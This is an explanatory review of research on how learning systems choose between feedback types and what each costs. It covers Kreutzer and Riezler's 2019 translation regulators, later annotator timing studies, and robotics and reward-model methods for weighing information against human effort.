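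Reg2 has the highest BLEU, ahead of FULL by 0.13 and SELF by 0.27. Kreutzer and Riezler say that it also has the best TER, but WEAK's is slightly lower, and so better. They suggest that the learner gains less from corrections here because literary translators follow the original less closely than translators of talks do. A correction then trains the learner to reproduce a free rewording it could hardly have predicted, while a marking only confirms the words it got right.

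The explanation is plausible and fits the TER scores, where WEAK does better than FULL, but it doesn't fit the test BLEU, where FULL is ahead. The order changes again on the development set, where Reg3 comes first, SELF reaches 14.75, and FULL, which improves only late in the pass, ends at 14.53. Differences of this size are hard to interpret when FULL trails SELF on one set of 2,000 sentences and beats it on another. The experiment does show that the regulators still worked on new text without retraining, since all three beat the baseline by at least 0.6 BLEU. But if they had mainly learned proportions, a fixed mix in the same proportions might have worked equally well.

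Only the relative costs are useful, because the absolute numbers can't be right. A billion edits for 46,770 sentences is over 21,000 edits per sentence, which is several pages of typing. The 2,000 clicks per sentence for WEAK are also impossible, since nobody can mark more words than a sentence has. Kreutzer's thesis repeats the figures unchanged. A single counting error may have inflated them all, because the proportions between the methods are similar to those for the TED talks (FULL again costs about 24 times as much as Reg3). The program may have added the running total after each of the roughly 1,460 batches instead of only the new costs. This would multiply the figures by about 730, and dividing by 730 gives a believable 29 edits or 3 clicks per sentence.

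### The comparison with active learning

Kreutzer and Riezler also used the books to compare their regulators with active learning. Their active learner received full corrections for a fixed share of each batch (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%) and did not train on the rest. It selected the sentences on which it was least certain, measured by average token entropy, which is high when the learner spreads its probability over many possible words. On the development set, all the regulators reached a higher BLEU than any of these active learners, at lower cost. Kreutzer and Riezler conclude that mixing feedback types offers "large improvements" over standard active learning of this kind.

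The regulators could also use feedback that took less human effort, while the active learner had only corrections. Kreutzer and Riezler's other results suggest that this difference accounts for most of the regulators' lead. The active learner reached the same quality with corrections for half the sentences as with corrections for all of them, and full correction led to 14.53 on the development set. Self-supervision, where the learner trains on its own output, reached 14.75 on the same sentences without corrections or any selection. A fairer comparison would have been with a learner that received corrections for the sentences it was uncertain about and used self-supervision for the rest. Any lead over that learner would have had to come from better choices or better proportions of feedback.

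The lead may also depend on the development set. FULL scored higher than Reg3 and Reg4 on the test sentences, but Kreutzer and Riezler give no test scores for the active learners. If the active learner that corrects half the sentences matched FULL there too, it would beat two of the three regulators on quality, though not on cost.

Uncertainty may also not have been a good way to choose sentences. Correcting half of them worked as well as correcting all, but Kreutzer and Riezler don't compare this with correcting a random half, which might have worked too. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues, 2026) compares six selection strategies with random selection, using three language models and three language pairs. When selecting 100 sentences at a time, the strategies beat random selection in only 7 of 54 cases,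 and average token entropy was significantly better in none of its nine. The models learned more from sentences they already translated fairly well than from the difficult ones that active learning tends to select. Flores and colleagues used newer models and no more than 500 sentences at a time, so the result may not hold for the tens of thousands of sentences in the books experiment. But it makes beating entropy-based selection less impressive than it looked in 2019.

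## What feedback costs with real people, and how later methods choose it

The 2019 experiments assigned the same cost to a click as to an edited character, because nobody had yet measured how long people take to give either kind of feedback. Kreutzer and colleagues measured this a year later with ten annotators, all native German speakers with very good English. Eight were studying translation or interpreting, and two were studying computational linguistics. Each annotator was given 300 sentences from TED talks, machine-translated from English into German. They marked the wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between marking and correcting for each of the rest.

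### Five times the time, twenty times the actions

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it and required twenty times as many clicks and keystrokes (0.6 per character against 0.03). The unit of cost therefore matters a great deal for a regulator that divides improvement by cost. Ignoring the constant α, a correction would need to bring twenty times as much improvement as a marking to achieve the same ratio if cost is measured in clicks and keystrokes, but only five times as much if it is measured in seconds.

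The two ratios differ because marking is mostly reading. On average, a correction took 42 more actions and 42 more seconds than a marking. Given the ratios, a marking took roughly two clicks and ten seconds, and a correction took roughly 44 actions and a little over 50 seconds. The annotator must have spent most of those ten seconds reading both sentences and deciding what was wrong, which a count of clicks doesn't measure. The study's conclusion that markings need "several orders of magnitude less human annotation effort" overstates the saving by either measure.

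The annotators each received €100 and took between 2 and 4.5 hours, or €22 to €50 an hour. At those rates, a marking cost roughly 6 to 15 cents and a correction 30 to 75 cents.

When they could choose, the annotators marked 62% of the sentences. Yet six of the ten said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, although it was slower and the fee was fixed. The most common policy they described was to correct a translation if words were missing or in the wrong order, which markings can't express, and to mark it if only single words were wrong. The 2019 regulator was supposed to learn which type of feedback suits which sentence, but on the sentences that all ten annotators saw, their choices agreed no more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.008).

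### Less agreement, but the same gain

The annotators also agreed less about markings than about corrections. Alpha between annotators was 0.201 for markings and 0.542 for corrections. When the same person annotated a sentence again, alpha averaged 0.522 for markings and 0.820 for corrections. These figures measure agreement on how much of each sentence people marked or edited, not on which words.

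More agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Annotators changed 26% of the words when correcting translations, but marked only 12% as wrong in translations of similar quality. They left 273 sentences unmarked but only three uncorrected. Kreutzer and colleagues found that annotators often rewrote translations that were already fine when correcting, and sometimes missed real errors. For example, the system had changed the software name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the error remained after correction.

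The team then trained the translation system on each kind of feedback. In her thesis, Kreutzer added controls that used the same sentences without human feedback, or with reference translations instead. The last column shows METEOR, another reference-based score, which also credits some variant wordings.

| Training data | BLEU | TER | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.9 | 58.6 | 42.7 |
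| Human corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 57.9 | 44.2 |
| Human markings | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.2 |
| Random markings | 24.1 | 58.1 | 43.5 |
| Own outputs, correction sentences | 24.6 | 57.4 | 43.9 |
| Own outputs, marking sentences | 24.1 | 57.8 | 43.7 |
| References, correction sentences | 25.2 | 56.1 | 44.3 |
| References, marking sentences | 25.2 | 55.9 | 44.4 |

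Markings and corrections improved BLEU and TER equally. Collecting all the markings took about as long as collecting a fifth of the corrections, and that fifth helped less, so markings were the better use of an annotator's time. Kreutzer and colleagues say markings become more efficient than corrections only after about 5.5 hours of annotation, which is hard to reconcile with their timings, since 1,042 markings at about ten seconds each take only three hours.

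Training on corrections did slightly better than training on markings in a small human evaluation. Three bilingual raters compared 120 translations from each trained system with the starting model's. They preferred the new translation 49% of the time after training on corrections and 43% after training on markings. In both cases, they rated it worse than the old one about 35% of the time.

A control that trained on the system's own outputs weakens the case for both kinds of feedback. On the sentences that people had corrected, training on the uncorrected outputs gave the same BLEU and TER as training on the corrections, and only METEOR was better with the corrections. On the sentences that people had marked, training with the markings beat training on the outputs by 0.5 BLEU. But training on the outputs from one set of sentences rather than the other also changed BLEU by 0.5, so the choice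 of sentences, or chance, mattered as much as the annotators' effort.

Kreutzer suspects that scoring against references undervalues the corrections, because annotators reword things in ways the references don't. That may well be right, and no human evaluation compared the self-trained system with the others. Still, the strength of self-supervision in the 2019 paper evidently didn't come only from simulating the feedback. Judged by BLEU, skipping these ten people's feedback would often have been the right choice for a regulator.

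### Predicting the value of an answer

The 2019 regulator measures the value of feedback only after someone has given it. Robotics researchers have instead tried to estimate the value of an answer before asking for it. Their robots start with many candidate reward functions, because what the person wants isn't known exactly. Each function scores possible behaviour differently, and the person's answers are used to narrow down the candidates.

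Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the person chooses between two routes the robot could take. In a demonstration, she in effect chooses one route from all possible routes. Even switching the robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. The probability that she chooses option $c$ rises with its reward:

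$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward function and $\beta$ expresses how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and at very high values she always picks the best. With this model, the robot can work out how probable each answer is under each candidate, and so how much it would learn on average from asking. It picks the feedback type $i$ with the highest expected information gain:

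$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(c_i \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c_i \mid r')\, b(r')}\right]$$

where $b(r')$ is the robot's current belief in candidate $r'$. The fraction is large when an answer is much more probable under one candidate than on average. For example, suppose four candidates are equally probable, which is two bits of uncertainty. A reliable answer to a comparison that splits them evenly leaves two candidates and provides one bit. A demonstration that fits only one of them provides both bits. In their experiments, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at first and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. They note that costs would be easy to add to the rule, but they don't add them.

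This approach avoids two of the 2019 regulator's problems. Each question gets its own estimate, so 32 sentences don't have to share one score, and nobody has to supply reference translations to measure improvement. But it needs a good model of how people answer and a belief over reward functions that is small enough to compute with. The robots' reward functions typically had only a few weights, while a translation model has millions.

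It would also never choose self-supervision, because a model's own output contains no new information about what a person wants, so the expected information gain is zero. Yet training on that output improved the translations, so a learner can evidently gain something from an update besides information about the user. A rule for choosing between human feedback and self-training has to count both kinds of gain.

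### Adding costs

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, in *INQUIRE*, presented at a robotics conference in 2022, did include costs. Their robot could ask for a demonstration, a correction to its planned route, a preference between two routes, or a simple yes or no. It picked the type with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{expected information gain}}{\log(\text{cost})}$$

The costs, which were examples rather than measurements, were 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a yes-or-no answer. The logarithm makes high costs matter much less than they would in the 2019 reward. A demonstration costs four times as much as a yes-or-no answer but needs only 1.9 times the information to be chosen. The unit of cost matters here too, because multiplying every cost by ten would reduce the 1.9 to 1.4 without changing the ratios between the costs.

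Without costs, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to preferences; adding costs made it ask more yes-or-no questions. Averaged over the simulated tasks, it learned more accurately than robots that used only one type of question or one that always took three demonstrations before asking for preferences. The advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position, so that a second demonstration would mostly repeat the first. However, the teacher in these simulations was a program that knew the right answers.

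Real people also ignore questions. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, taught simulated robots to avoid unwanted side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. Their rule for choosing a feedback format $f$ includes the chance of getting an answer:

$$f^* = \arg\max_f \left[\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f \, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}\,\right]$$

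Here $\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person responds in that format, and $C(f)$ is the cost. $V_f$ is the gap that remained between the robot's predictions and its collected feedback when it last used the format, so a small gap favours the format. The second term is a bonus for formats the robot has rarely received, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far, $n_f$ is the number of times the robot has received that format, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two formats are otherwise equal, one that people answer half as often must have half the cost to rank equally.

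The rule relies on each format's past record plus some exploration, although Anand and Saisubramanian call this maximising information gain. In that respect, it is closer to the ε-greedy rule in the 2019 paper than to a rule that forecasts the next answer. Neither they nor Fitzgerald and colleagues cite Kreutzer and Riezler, so the methods are best read as separate answers to the same question.

In four simulated settings, the method did about as well as the alternatives or better. Corrections alone also worked well with few requests, but a person had to watch the robot constantly to give them. Asking for demonstrations before corrections helped a robot that pushed boxes, but the reverse order was better for one that avoided vases.

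The published version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues, 2026), adds a pilot study with 12 people and a study in which 30 people worked with a real robot arm. The team learned people's costs and response probabilities from earlier interactions instead of making them up, and they report that the method was practical and effective with the physical robot. They still assume that every answer is accurate and that a format has the same cost wherever the robot uses it, although Kreutzer and Riezler had objected to fixed costs like these.

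### How reliable the person is

The parameter $\beta$ has a large effect on how much information an answer provides. Suppose a robot has two equally probable guesses about what someone wants, and each guess favors a different one of two routes by one unit of reward. At $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better route 73% of the time, and her answer provides 0.16 bits. At $\beta = 3$, these figures rise to 95% and 0.72 bits.

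Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that reliability can also change which type of feedback is best. In simulations, demonstrations were most informative when people were reliable, but comparisons were most informative when they were not. This was true even when people were equally reliable at both. A person giving a demonstration can choose any possible route, so if she chooses almost at random, she will probably pick one that reveals little. In a comparison, she chooses between only two routes, which the robot has picked because her answer will be useful.

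Ghosal and colleagues ran a study with seven people, using controls that made demonstrations difficult. Estimating how reliable each person was for each type of feedback helped the robot learn, especially when it also chose which type to request. Overestimating people's reliability did more harm than underestimating it. The sample was small, and the researchers left out the time and effort of answering.

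They expected easier feedback to be more reliable, but in the translation study people were more consistent at correcting, which was the harder task. Reliability, like cost, therefore has to be measured for each task. In the 2019 simulation, neither reliability nor cost could vary between people.

### Information per second

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a system that learns to tell words with positive connotations from words with negative ones. It can ask a person to label one word, to pick the most positive or most negative word from a list and label it, or to rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end. It chooses the question type and list length that give the most expected information per second, based on measurements of how long people take to answer.

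To find out how long the answers take, they recruited people online and kept timings from 83 for picking and 63 for ranking. Picking from a list of $n$ words took about $4.01 + 0.63n$ seconds, and ranking took about $-0.32 + 4.41n$. Labelling one word took 4.37 seconds. The first three columns below give their results for lists of four words, and the last is the number of questions times the seconds per question.

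| Question | Seconds each | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick from four and label | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and divide | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs 85% fewer questions than labelling but takes only about 42% less time, and picking is slightly faster overall. Counting questions therefore overstates the benefit of ranking, much as counting clicks overstated the benefit of error markings. The system forecast that ranking ten words, the most it allowed, would be best. For picking, lists of three were best. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that choosing questions by information per second cut learning time by more than 57% compared with using labels alone.

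That saving comes from a simulation. The response times came from people, but a program answered the questions, using scores that people had given the words in an earlier dataset. The result also depends on the interface. With different assumed response times, the best option was to ask for a choice between just two words.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, who don't cite the 2019 paper either, found that the relative value of the question types stayed about the same throughout learning. Their system can therefore fix the type at the start and then choose only the words. Reg3 also ended up with a fairly constant mix of feedback types. In both cases, most of the benefit may come from a good general policy, and choosing the feedback type anew each time may add little.

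### When the cheap option is another AI

Kreutzer's thesis contains an early case of machine-generated feedback. She used the human corrections to train a second model, built on the pretrained language model BERT, to correct translations. The corrections helped more when used this way, giving a BLEU score of 26.4, against 24.6 when the translation system was trained on them directly.

With today's language models, the choice is often whether a person or an AI should judge which of two answers is better. These judgements train a reward model, which predicts what people prefer. *HyPER*, a method by Miranda and colleagues (2025), decides which pairs of answers go to people and which to an AI. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), it does this by predicting how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels. Because it evaluates whole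 mixtures, it doesn't need to know how much each label contributed, which the 2019 regulator couldn't work out. Miranda and colleagues tested the reward models directly and also used them to pick the best of several answers. They left open whether the gains carry over to training a language model on the preferences.

Unlike self-supervision, an AI label can give the learner information it doesn't have, since the label comes from another model, but it also has a cost. Both differences would matter to a regulator. In the 2019 scheme, where a whole batch shares one score, even a small cost would put AI labels at a disadvantage against skipping sentences, which costs nothing.

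AI labels can also be consistently wrong. When several people label carelessly, their mistakes partly cancel out, but if an AI rates long answers higher than people do, collecting more of its labels only strengthens that bias in the learner. If the same AI also measures the learner's improvement, the regulator will treat the bias as progress. People therefore still have to make some of the judgements used to measure improvement, even when they supply little of the training data.

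It also matters whose judgement the feedback reflects. *Who Should We Listen to More?* assigns a limited budget of human feedback to selected comparisons and uses AI judgements for the rest. It then trains a model on both and assesses how well the labels represent several personas with different preferences. An AI may predict one group's preferences well and another's badly, which makes human labels more useful for the group it predicts badly. Kreutzer and Riezler did not need to consider this, because a single reference translation stood in for all potential users.
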